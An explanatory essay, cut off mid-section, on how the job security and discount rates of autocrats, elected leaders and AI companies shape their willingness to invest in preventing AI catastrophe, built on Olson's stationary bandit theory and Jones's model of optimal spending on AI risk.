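# Time Horizons of Secure Rulers, Elected Governments and Companies in AI Safety Investment

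## What a time horizon is and what counts as AI safety investment

A decision-maker's time horizon is how far ahead they count costs and benefits when making a decision. Political economists have long argued that horizons depend on how secure people are in their posts. A dictator who expects thirty more years in power has reason to build ports and schools, since he can later tax the trade and the graduates' earnings. An elected politician looks ahead to the next election, and a company manager to the next earnings report.

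Governments and a handful of companies now face a choice of this kind over artificial intelligence. They can spend money or hold back development now to make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely. The benefit is avoiding a disaster that might otherwise happen at an unknown date, quite possibly after the people who made the choice have left their posts.

### Discounting and the hazard of losing office

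Discounting means counting a future gain or loss for less than the same gain or loss today, and the discount rate is the yearly percentage markdown. At a discount rate of 2%, a loss of 100 in ten years counts the same as a loss of 82 today (100 divided by 1.02 ten times over), while at 20% it counts the same as a loss of 16. Someone with the 2% rate would therefore pay about five times as much to prevent the loss as someone with the 20% rate, even if they agree on its size and date.

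The British government's rules for appraising public projects set separate rates for several reasons to discount. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets 0.5% a year for impatience. It adds 1% for catastrophic risk, meaning unpredictable disruptions that a project's own appraisal leaves out, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and will value an extra pound less, for a total of 3.5%. For effects on health and life, HM Treasury drops the 2%, reasoning that a year of life is worth no less to a richer person. The worst harm from an AI catastrophe is loss of life, so it makes sense to drop the 2% there too.

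The 1% is the interesting part, because it is a yearly probability of an event and HM Treasury simply adds it to the impatience. A yearly chance of losing office works in the same way. Suppose a leader cares about a harm only if he is still in post when it arrives. Let r be his time preference, T the number of years until the harm, and h the hazard of losing office: the yearly probability that removal, defeat, replacement or death ends his time in post. Impatience alone shrinks the harm to exp(-rT) of its size, where exp is the exponential function, which marks the harm down continuously instead of once a year. The chance that he is still there after T years is exp(-hT). Multiplying the two gives

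weight = exp(-(r + h)T)

and the sum r + h is his effective discount rate. A ruler with a time preference of 2% and almost no risk of removal gives a harm ten years off a weight of 0.82. A minister with the same 2% and a hazard of 18% gives it 0.14, exactly what someone with a job for life and a time preference of 20% would give it. (Continuous discounting accounts for the small difference from the 16 above.) The minister may be as patient a person as the ruler. He has about a one-in-six chance of lasting the decade, and he acts accordingly.

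How much this matters depends heavily on T. For a harm two years away, the two weights are 0.96 and 0.67, a fairly small gap. For a harm thirty years away, they are 0.55 and 0.002. The case for secure rulers is therefore weak if dangerous AI is close and much stronger if it is far off, and forecasters disagree about how far off it is.

The formula also assumes that the harm stops mattering to a leader on the day he leaves office, which is often false for this danger. A former prime minister and her grandchildren can still die in an engineered pandemic. If the minister in the example keeps half his concern after leaving office, the weight he gives the harm rises from 0.14 to about 0.48. A leader who has left office does escape the blame and loss of power that a catastrophe would bring to whoever is in charge. The hazard h therefore applies in full to the political part of the loss and hardly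 at all to the leader's own survival.

A background risk of disaster makes most projects less worth starting, since the disaster may destroy what they build, but a project that prevents the disaster is most valuable when the disaster would otherwise have happened. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which HM Treasury commissioned from independent economists, recommended a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for those that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. A benefit of 100 that arrives in thirty years is worth 64 today at the lower rate and 41 at the higher one. The government has lowered its headline rate to 3% following the review, according to the University of York (2026). AI safety seems to fit the lower rate. But these rates are for officials to use on society's behalf, and neither includes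 an h for the minister who signs the budget.

### The ruler, the elected government and the company

A secure ruler is an autocrat who expects to hold power for a long time and faces little near-term risk of removal. His h is close to his risk of dying. The economist Mancur Olson argued that such a ruler invests in his country because he expects to keep collecting revenue from it. Many autocrats are not secure in this sense, and a general who fears the next coup may have a higher h than any prime minister. An old ruler can be secure from removal and still have few years left, unless he also counts his heirs' years in power.

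The next election is supposed to set an elected government's horizon, in two ways. First, the government may lose, a possibility that h already covers. Second, voters judge it by results they can see before they vote, and they cannot easily tell a capable government from one that has achieved good results now by making later ones worse. Political economists call the resulting underinvestment electoral myopia. Parties and civil services outlast individual leaders, so a state can have a longer horizon than its leader.

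Company managers answer to investors, above all for meeting the quarterly profit forecast. This earnings pressure gives managers a reason to cut spending that pays off later. The problem arises if shareholders judge managers on quarterly results because they can observe little else. Shareholders need not be short-sighted, since a share price in principle reflects all of a company's future profits. Founder control, meaning share or voting rules that let a company's founders overrule outside shareholders, removes much of the pressure and puts a chief executive in a position similar to a secure ruler's.

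In all these cases, h depends partly on what the decision-maker does. A tax cut before an election lowers h. Spending to prevent a disaster that then doesn't happen wins few votes and may well raise h, and missing a profit forecast may raise it too. An effective discount rate that treats h as fixed will therefore understate how strongly decision-makers favor the present.

### AI catastrophe and AI safety investment

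An AI catastrophe is very large, lasting harm, up to human extinction, caused by misuse of AI systems or loss of human control over them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause and severity. Misuse means people using AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Systemic risks, their third category, include mass unemployment and a slow erosion of human skills. Most of these fall outside the definition above because they need not involve misuse or loss of control. The definition includes both the risks they call catastrophic, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and those they call existential, from which humanity could never recover.

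What counts as safety work is more contested. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include every effort to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy violations, and they object to reserving the word "safety" for catastrophes from future systems. There are good reasons to define a research field their way, but the narrow meaning is more useful for a question about time horizons. A biased hiring tool does its damage within months, and the people it harms can complain before the next election, so even a short-sighted government has some reason to act.

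AI safety investment is money, computing power, staff or speed that an actor gives up now to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Speed is easy to miss because it appears in no budget. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI lab (a company that develops the most advanced systems) that divides its chips among paying customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. If the lab takes extra computing power for safety from the customers' share, it gives up revenue without delaying new capabilities. If it takes that power from research into stronger models, it gives up speed, and new capabilities arrive later.

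The two can have very different effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such labs competing during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario. Raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% while they keep racing lowers the probability to 54%. A common rule that lengthens the period to 69 months lowers it to 4%.

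Those exact numbers aren't reliable, because the gain from delay comes from Gan's assumption that safety knowledge grows every month and makes each later model less dangerous. Gan also shows that delay can increase risk. If all the danger comes from having models in use and is the same at every level of capability, a slower lab is exposed to it for more months. Giving up speed is therefore a safety investment only if something useful happens during the delay.

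An actor can easily invest in AI safety without slowing AI development, or do the reverse. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, does not address how fast they develop AI. A government could cap the size of training runs without paying any safety researchers.

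Investment in AI safety is hard to measure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's paper on computing power cites both. The two percentages can't be compared because the first is a share of a fixed stock of chips and the second is a share of a yearly budget. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway.

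### Patience, stake and belief

An actor may spend little on AI safety because it is short-sighted, because it has little to lose, or because it thinks the danger isn't real. These explanations concern its patience, stake and belief. The effective discount rate measures patience. Stake is the share of the total loss that falls on the actor. Belief is the probability the actor gives to the catastrophe, together with its confidence that spending would help. The value of prevention to the actor is roughly the product of belief, stake, the size of the loss and the weight from the formula above. With equal stakes and a harm ten years away, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and discounts at 2% a year will spend about as much as a worrier who puts it at 6% and discounts at 20%, so an observer could not tell them apart by their budgets alone.

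Even a weak belief in AI risk can justify a lot of spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who discounts at 3% a year and puts the risk at about 1%, near the bottom of the range among AI experts. This planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the value American regulators put on a life, about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. But in simulations he described to Gilson (2026), the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of cases, because the risk was negligible or the spending did nothing to reduce it. Even a patient actor will sensibly spend nothing if it believes either of these things.

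Both calculations also concern a whole society, which bears the whole loss, whereas a company bears only part of it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose at every moment how fast to advance. Each firm weights its future profits by exp(-rt - Λ), where t is time and Λ is the disaster hazard that has built up by then, so the risk of disaster adds to the discounting from impatience, just as h does for a politician. A lower discount rate favours restraint in their model. However, the firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account. A very patient company could still race if it ignored the harm to everyone else.

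Grey and Segerie's list of existential outcomes includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Most people would consider that a catastrophe, but a secure ruler who expects to run the regime might consider it a gain. A longer time horizon would make it more attractive to him.

Rivalry can also lead an actor to race however patient it is. In Gan's racing model, three labs discount the future at only 0.25% a month. Each counts just a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the effect of impatience to 0.75%. At the speed Gan assumes, a month of delay would cut the accumulated hazard by 8.3 percentage points, so impatience and a small stake explain little of why the labs do not slow down. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. However, Gan chose the strength of that contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, and the share attributed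 to it would shrink if real companies were much less patient than the model's. In Jones's verbal account of the same reasoning, each lab concludes that it should stay in the race because its own restraint would change little and it may be safer than its rivals.

Almost no study directly compares AI safety spending with the tenure of the people who decide on it. The spending is recent, few countries have leading AI companies, and hardly any of those countries have a secure ruler. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a related problem, in which governments adopt AI in public administration faster than they build safeguards, partly because AI increases capacity quickly while safeguards require new laws and independent staff. The paper covers the abuse of administrative power after a change of government, but not catastrophe.

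Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies of how long-serving rulers invest in general, how governments prepare for floods and epidemics, and what companies cut when profits fall short. These studies are fairly informative about patience, less so about stake, and much less so about belief because, unlike floods, an AI catastrophe is something many people in power still doubt will happen.

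## Olson's argument that a secure ruler invests in the future

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, concluded that a king has a reason to maintain his country, but also a reason to charge everyone in it as much as he can get. He was examining a defense of monarchy that the political scientist Edward Banfield recorded from a villager in southern Italy. The villager reasoned that a king owns his country and will therefore maintain it, just as the owner of a house repairs the wiring when it fails. Olson thought a majority of voters would usually treat the country better than a king would.

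### From roving bandits to a settled ruler

Olson begins with a country that has no government. Roving bandits take everything they find, because other bandits would take whatever they left. Farmers who expect to lose their harvest plant little, so there is soon little to steal.

Olson then considers a "stationary bandit", who seizes a territory, keeps other bandits out and stays. If he takes a fixed part of every harvest and lets people keep the rest, they will plant more, and over the years he will collect more than he could by looting. He has a reason to forbid murder, because his subjects pay his taxes. He also has a reason to pay for roads or courts whenever his share of the income they add exceeds their cost. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed the bandits in it. Most people there apparently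 preferred him to the bandits.

A stationary bandit has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society so large that its gains and losses substantially affect him. An autocrat's stake is his tax revenue. He raises the tax rate until any further increase would discourage so much work that revenue would fall, and he keeps whatever he does not spend on public goods.

A settled ruler may make a country more productive, as Olson claimed, without making his subjects better off. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, models a population that divides itself between producers and bandits until a ruler arrives and hires guards. Output per head rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but the ruler keeps the entire increase and producers still earn 0.25. If he is better at extracting wealth than the bandits were, producers' earnings fall to about 0.15, less than they earned under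 anarchy.

### How much a ruler spends on public goods

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, reprinted the 1996 article in which they turned this story into a model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, set out the same model in a few equations. Let Y be national output, G the amount the ruler spends on public goods, and t the share of output that he takes in tax. He chooses t and G to maximise

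tY − G

which is the revenue he has left for himself. One more unit of public goods costs him 1 and brings him t times the extra output. He therefore stops spending where one more unit yields 1/t units of output. An autocrat who takes half of everything (t = 0.5) stops at a yield of 2. He turns down a road that would add 1.8 to national output at a cost of 1, because only 0.9 of that would reach him.

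When output rises, a ruling majority collects more tax and its members also earn more at work. Suppose its members earn half of national output after tax and transfer another quarter to themselves through taxes. Their total stake is 0.75 of output, so they build the road and keep investing until another dollar would add less than 1/0.75, or about $1.33, to output.

The difference in spending can be large. Suppose output is 20 times the square root of public spending, and taxes do no damage to incentives. The best level of spending for the whole society is 100, which produces 200. The autocrat spends 25 and the country produces 100, of which he collects 50 and keeps 25 after covering the spending. The majority spends about 56 and the country produces 150. If the autocrat raised spending to 100, he would collect 100 and have nothing left after covering it, so he has no reason to spend close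 to that much.

Olson thought majorities invest more than autocrats such as the stationary bandit. McGuire and Olson went further and showed that a majority with a large enough share of the country's earnings stops redistributing and uses taxes only to buy public goods. Its members pay the same share of the cost as they receive of the benefit, so they buy the ideal amount. Small groups behave far worse by the same reasoning. Olson calculated that a lobby whose members earn 1% of national income has no reason to stop seeking favours until those favours cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

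McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found cases in which an autocrat spends more on public capital than a government acting for everyone would. In these cases, the autocrat's taxes depress the economy so badly that he spends more to recover part of the loss. Olson also predicted that majorities tax less than autocrats, but this looks doubtful because Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, found that more democratic countries tend to have larger public sectors.

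### Why a short reign leads to confiscation

The formula tY − G does not depend on how long the ruler expects to last. Skaperdas points out that McGuire and Olson did not formally argue that a ruler who stays is better, because their model is static. The claim that secure tenure produces investment comes from Olson's 1993 verbal account.

In Olson's account, an autocrat who cares only about the next year will seize any asset that is worth more than a year's tax on it. He will also repudiate his debts and print money. Suppose he could seize a farm and sell it for 100, or leave it alone and collect 5 a year in tax. The tax is worth 5 divided by his effective discount rate, which is his time preference plus his yearly chance of losing power. At a rate of 2% the tax is worth 250, so he leaves the farm alone, but at 20% it is worth only 25 and he seizes it. The two options are equal at 5%, so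 a ruler with a time preference of 2% will seize the farm once his yearly chance of losing power exceeds 3%, which is a fairly low risk for a dictator. This calculation ignores the alarm that a seizure would cause among other owners, which should make him somewhat more careful.

Even an autocrat who intends to leave property alone has trouble convincing his subjects that he will. No court can hold him to a promise, and his subjects know he may become insecure and change his mind, so they invest less than they would if they trusted him. The economists Grossman and Noh formalised part of this argument. In their model, the lowest tax rate a ruler can credibly promise falls as he cares more about future revenue, and he cares more about it when the political system is stable.

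Whether a ruler invests depends on both his stake and his patience. If a public work costs 1 today and adds y to output every year thereafter, a ruler builds it when y is larger than his effective discount rate divided by his stake. A secure autocrat with a rate of 2% and a stake of 0.5 requires a return of 4% a year. An insecure autocrat with the same stake and a rate of 20% requires 40%. An elected leader who also discounts at 20% but acts for a majority with a stake of 0.75 requires about 27%. The elected leader would invest more than the secure autocrat only if his rate were below 3%.

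With a time preference of 2%, that allows a yearly hazard of only 1%, and hardly any elected leader is that safe. Olson's ranking of majorities above autocrats therefore holds against a secure ruler only if something other than the leader's tenure sets the government's horizon. Voters who expect to live in the country for decades might set it, and so might a permanent civil service. If the leader's tenure sets it, the secure autocrat's patience easily outweighs his smaller stake.

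### Heirs and successors

Olson thought few autocrats were secure in this sense. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate any institution strong enough to choose his successor and enforce the choice, because it could also remove him. So nobody can be sure who will rule next, and this uncertainty shortens time horizons throughout the country. Olson expected rapid growth under autocracy to last for the reigns of one or two dictators at most. He found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected property rights.

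Hereditary succession is a partial remedy. The king's son is almost never the most able candidate, but a struggle is less likely when people generally agree that he will inherit. A king who cares about his son's reign also has a reason to plan for it. Olson remarks that subjects have good reason to mean it when they wish the king a long life.

Hereditary succession can considerably increase the weight a ruler gives to a distant harm. A ruler whom nobody can remove, with a time preference of 2% and a 5% yearly risk of dying, gives a harm twenty years away a weight of 0.25. If he is certain that his son will succeed him and cares about the son's reign as much as his own, the weight rises to 0.67.

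The economist Bryan Caplan also considers succession, but he asks why totalitarian states have not lasted longer. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) treats a lasting one as a possible global catastrophe. An earlier excerpt on the economics website Econlib (2005) gives some of his reasoning. Military defeat ended Hitler's regime in under thirteen years, while in China, Deng Xiaoping began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". A totalitarian state that shares the world with freer ones has to expose possible successors to demoralizing influences.

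Longer lives would postpone the problem. If medicine cut the ruler's yearly risk of dying from 5% to 1%, he would give the harm twenty years away a weight of 0.55 even without an heir. AI might lengthen his horizon more than medicine would. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that AI systems do not die and that a regime could therefore use them to keep itself unchanged for millennia. A ruler who hopes for this has more reason to be cautious, because he has more to lose from an AI catastrophe, but he also has a reason to speed up AI development so that he is still alive to use advanced AI when it arrives.

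### Rulers who lose power when their country develops

Olson assumes that investment makes a ruler richer without making him less safe. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, drops this assumption. In his model a ruling group receives a share s of the economy's output and decides how much to spend on infrastructure. Infrastructure raises output, but it also helps opponents organise and so increases the chance that they take power. The group stops spending where

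s × extra output = 1 + d × p × (V − W)

Here d is the discount factor, the weight the group gives to the next period, and p is how much one more unit of infrastructure raises the chance of losing power. V is the value of holding power and W is the value of being out of it. The last term is a political loss that makes the group stop building earlier. Without that term, the rule is the same as McGuire and Olson's.

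Patience further discourages investment in this model, because a patient group cares more about losing power later. If the chance of losing power is 10% a period, raising the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.98 roughly doubles the political loss from the same infrastructure. A larger stake has mixed effects because it increases both the group's return on investment and the value of staying in office. Robinson finds that a larger stake clearly encourages investment only while it is small enough that people outside the ruling group don't want to take over. Oil and minerals also discourage investment, since they make power more valuable without making infrastructure more productive.

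A defender of Olson has a good reply to Robinson's result about patience. Infrastructure in Robinson's model lasts for a single period and pays off within it, so a patient ruler gains no more from it than an impatient one. Olson was writing about investments whose returns arrive late, and because Robinson leaves these out, his model includes the disadvantage of patience without its benefit.

The reply does not work against *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024), a University of Nottingham working paper. In Park's model, infrastructure lasts from one period to the next, so patience brings benefits as well as costs. Infrastructure creates skilled jobs, parents educate their children to compete for them, and educated citizens are more likely to adopt democratic values and join revolts. The dictator invests heavily while the country is poor, then cuts back as the middle class grows.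 Park finds that a dictator who looks further ahead settles at a lower level of development, because slower growth keeps him in power longer.

One of Park's examples is South Korea, where he reports that the government performed worse after the dictator rewrote the constitution in 1972 to secure his long-term rule. This is nearly the opposite of what Olson would predict. But it is only one case, and Park also counts South Korea among the Asian economies that grew by more than 6% a year for three decades.

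A defender of Olson can answer that neither model describes a secure ruler. In Park's model, the economy grows constantly if the middle class poses no threat and investment is profitable. Robinson finds that the encompassing interest works as Olson described when nobody wants to take the ruling group's place. This answer is fair, but it limits the theory to rulers who are safe from the consequences of their own investments as well as from their present rivals, and there are probably few such rulers.

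Development can also make a ruler safer, since a richer regime can buy off more of its opponents. Economists built a model on this assumption, solved it by computer, and found a threshold level of starting capital. Above it, the dictator invests, growth makes him safer, and greater safety gives him a reason to invest more. A rich enough dictatorship grows faster than a benevolent planner would choose, because growth prolongs the dictator's rule. Below the threshold, his opponents would probably overthrow him before investment made him safe, so he takes what he can and lets the economy decline.

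The threshold is lower for patient dictators and for secure ones, which agrees with Olson. But security here depends partly on investment, so two equally patient dictators may behave in opposite ways because one inherited a poorer country. Whether a long horizon helps therefore depends on whether the particular investment strengthens or weakens the ruler's hold on power.

### Rulers who want power more than revenue

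In *Are stationary bandits better?*, a blog post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen questions Olson's treatment of the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximising firm. He suggests that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power, or something more idiosyncratic. He also argues that a settled ruler may fight harder against liberalisation than a roving bandit because he has more to lose, which is close to Robinson's point.

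Olson had part of an answer. He wrote that the main costs of autocrats come from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, all of which require revenue. A ruler who wants an army still needs a productive country to pay for it. Stalin, in Olson's view, found a way to extract a larger share of output for the regime's purposes than any earlier government. This reasoning explains Soviet steel mills well enough, but it is less convincing where a ruler knowingly damages the economy to break a group he distrusts, because he is then giving up revenue to gain power.

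The objection matters for AI mainly because a ruler who wants power gives up different things by holding back AI development than one who wants revenue. Both would lose everything in human extinction. The revenue-maximiser who holds back gives up some growth, which he can compare with the danger. The ruler who wants power gives up a possible military lead and a better means of watching his subjects, and he may value these far above their effect on tax receipts.

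### Which premises hold for AI safety

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the ruler's whole tax base and kill the ruler too. AI safety fits Olson's argument better than roads do in this respect, because a ruler can live comfortably in a country with bad roads.

Olson's argument applies less well to a catastrophe that kills many people but spares the ruler. A ruler who cares only about revenue values a subject at the taxes that person would have paid. Someone who produces $80,000 a year and pays half of it in tax for forty years is worth at most $1.6 million to the treasury, while American regulators value a life at $10 million. Voters value their own lives at far more than the tax they pay. The autocrat's stake in preventing mass death is therefore well below his share of national output, and the gap between his stake and an elected majority's is wider than the gap between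 0.5 and 0.75 in the earlier example.

A secure ruler's encompassing interest also covers only his own territory. If the dangerous system is being developed abroad, his own safety spending may do little to protect him, and he has no reason to count the foreign lives it might save. Olson noted that war shortens an autocrat's horizon when it makes him doubt which territory he will hold. A ruler who is safe at home but fears a rival with stronger AI is in much the same position.

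Robinson's and Park's mechanism seems weaker for AI safety than for schools and roads, because paying researchers to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour does not create a middle class that could threaten the ruler. Some safety measures could still threaten him, especially independent inspectors and staff who are free to report failures. An autocrat might therefore willingly pay for technical research but refuse the oversight that would reveal whether it had worked.

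Olson admitted that elected leaders' horizons are perhaps even shorter than a typical autocrat's, and that democracies lose considerable efficiency as a result. He thought private citizens make up for much of this loss because, under secure law, they sign long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, whatever the government is doing. This does not work for AI safety, because protection from a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing, and Olson's theory of collective action predicts that large groups will not provide such a good voluntarily. The government's own horizon therefore matters more for AI safety than for economic growth.

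Olson's argument assumes that a ruler will see a return on his investment within his reign, and this is the premise AI safety is least likely to meet. A ruler who builds a canal sees tax receipts rise and can decide whether to build another. If he pays for AI safety and no catastrophe follows, he cannot tell whether the money prevented one or there was never any danger. Thirty secure years would give him plenty of time to benefit from prevention, but he might learn very little about whether it works, so he would have to act on a belief that his tenure does not give him.

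## A calculation of how much each actor would spend

Jones asked what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In his model, one representative person earns an income, spends part of it on prevention and consumes the rest. After a set number of years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and survivors face no further danger from it. The model therefore gives the best level of spending for someone who bears the whole loss. Replacing Jones's discount rate with those of a secure ruler, an elected government and a company shows how much their time horizons affect that level.

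### Jones's model

Let s be the share of income that goes to prevention. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. At American regulators' $10 million a life and average consumption of about $56,000 a year, that comes to roughly 180 years. He then takes deliberately low figures for the other two terms, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

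0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On this rough sum, a society should spend at least 1.8% of GDP a year.

The full model gives a much higher figure. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arises after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The elasticity at that level is 0.275, compared with 0.01 in the rough calculation, which explains most of the difference.

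Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much of it money can remove, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied both, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the first dollar of prevention saved less than a dollar's worth of life. In the baseline case, he estimates that the first dollar returns about $3, so spending would not be worthwhile if money were five times less effective or if the risk were only 0.1%.

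None of these figures includes any weight for future generations. The person in the model wants only to go on living and consuming, so a ruler or politician who cares nothing for posterity can still have a strong reason to spend. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% and the simulation average to 18.4%.

However, the 15.8% looks far too high on Jones's assumptions. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $136,000 per American. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The units seem to be mismatched, because s is a share of income over the model's ten-year period, but the equation uses a value of life suited to a one-year period. With the units matched, the equation gives zero spending at a risk of 1%. Spending becomes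 worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4% and reaches 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The same correction cuts the rough estimate to 0.18%, and the simulation average would fall too.

The corrected figures are low because money removes so little of the risk in the baseline case. Heavy spending is still justified if one accepts AI researchers' estimates of the danger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected equation gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year.

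It is hard to see how a country could usefully spend that much on research. Economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* put all AI investment at about 1% of American GDP and noted that most proposals for reducing the risk affect AI development itself. The percentages probably make more sense as the total a society should be willing to give up, including income lost if AI arrives later.

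### The weights of the three actors

Jones's discount rate of 1% gives a harm ten years away a weight of 0.90. An actor who cares about the harm only while in post gives it a weight of exp(-(r + h)T), where r is the actor's time preference, h is the yearly hazard of losing office and T is the number of years until the harm. Suppose all political leaders have a time preference of 2%. A secure ruler with a 3% hazard can expect to last another 33 years and has an effective discount rate of 5%. An elected leader with a 20% hazard can expect to last five years and has a rate of 22%. A company might discount at 10%, roughly the yearly return that investors could demand. These rates are illustrative, and real rulers, leaders and companies vary widely around them.

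| Years until the harm | Secure ruler (5%) | Company (10%) | Elected leader (22%) | Ruler's weight ÷ elected leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 164 |

The corrected version of Jones's equation converts these weights into spending, assuming each actor counts the whole society's loss while in post. For a 10% risk ten years away, the ruler would spend 11.5% of GDP a year. Someone with the company's discount rate would spend 6.0%, and the elected leader would spend nothing.

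The elected leader spends nothing because even the first dollar would return less than it costs. If the harm is ten years away, the ruler starts to spend once the risk exceeds 3.5%, the company at 5.8% and the elected leader at 19%. If it is two years away, the thresholds fall to 1.9%, 2.1% and 2.6%. An elected leader who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5% would pay to prevent a catastrophe expected in 2028 but not one expected in 2036, while a ruler who accepts it would pay to prevent either.

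The ruler and the elected leader share the same time preference, so the ruler's advantage depends only on the difference between their hazards. But if that time preference is high, neither will spend. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted at about 33% a year on average, against about 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, the ruler would still give a harm ten years away 5.5 times as much weight as the elected leader would, but his own weight would be only 0.03.

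Rulers who are secure in office may still have this kind of impatience. *Why wait?* (2026), a study of decisions about time in biology, economics and machine learning, reports that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals. Most of the impatience measured in experiments must therefore have some other cause, which may affect secure rulers too.

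### When dangerous AI may arrive

Forecasts made in late 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future that year, but considers it a realistic possibility.

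The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update from the group shortened its timelines slightly again.

At the other end, a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, points out that this panel used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report*, by contrast, predicted "AGI 2027" without defining it. Forecasters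 therefore disagree about dates partly because they mean different things by AGI. A catastrophe could also come before any of these milestones, or years after them.

The ruler gives a catastrophe in 2028 only about 1.4 times as much weight as the elected leader does, and differences in belief or stake could easily matter more than that. For a catastrophe in 2050, the ruler's weight is about 59 times as large. The horizon argument therefore matters little to someone who expects the danger before 2030, but a great deal to someone who expects it in the late 2030s or later.

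The recent record favours the forecasts with earlier dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasters who were wrong about the next model could still be right about 2050.

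A sensible leader would allow for more than one possible date. Suppose an elected leader thinks a catastrophe is equally likely to come in two years or in thirty. The leader's average weight is then 0.32, and a ruler with the same beliefs has an average of 0.56, only 1.7 times as high. If both give the early date just a one-in-ten chance, the ruler's average is 4.4 times the leader's. The figure of 164 applies only to leaders who are certain that the danger is thirty years away, and few people who follow the subject could be certain of that now.

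The years in the table are counted from the day an actor spends the money, which can be long before the danger. Gan finds that a lab should do much of its safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risk. A government deciding in 2015 whether to pay for research against a catastrophe in 2028 was looking thirteen years ahead, and at that distance a secure ruler gives the catastrophe nine times as much weight as an elected leader does. Short horizons may therefore explain governments' low spending on AI safety a decade ago better than they explain what governments do now.

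### If the catastrophe kills people in and out of office

The table applies the hazard of losing office to the whole loss. That hazard does not apply to the part of the loss that concerns the leader's own survival, which depends on the leader's age instead.

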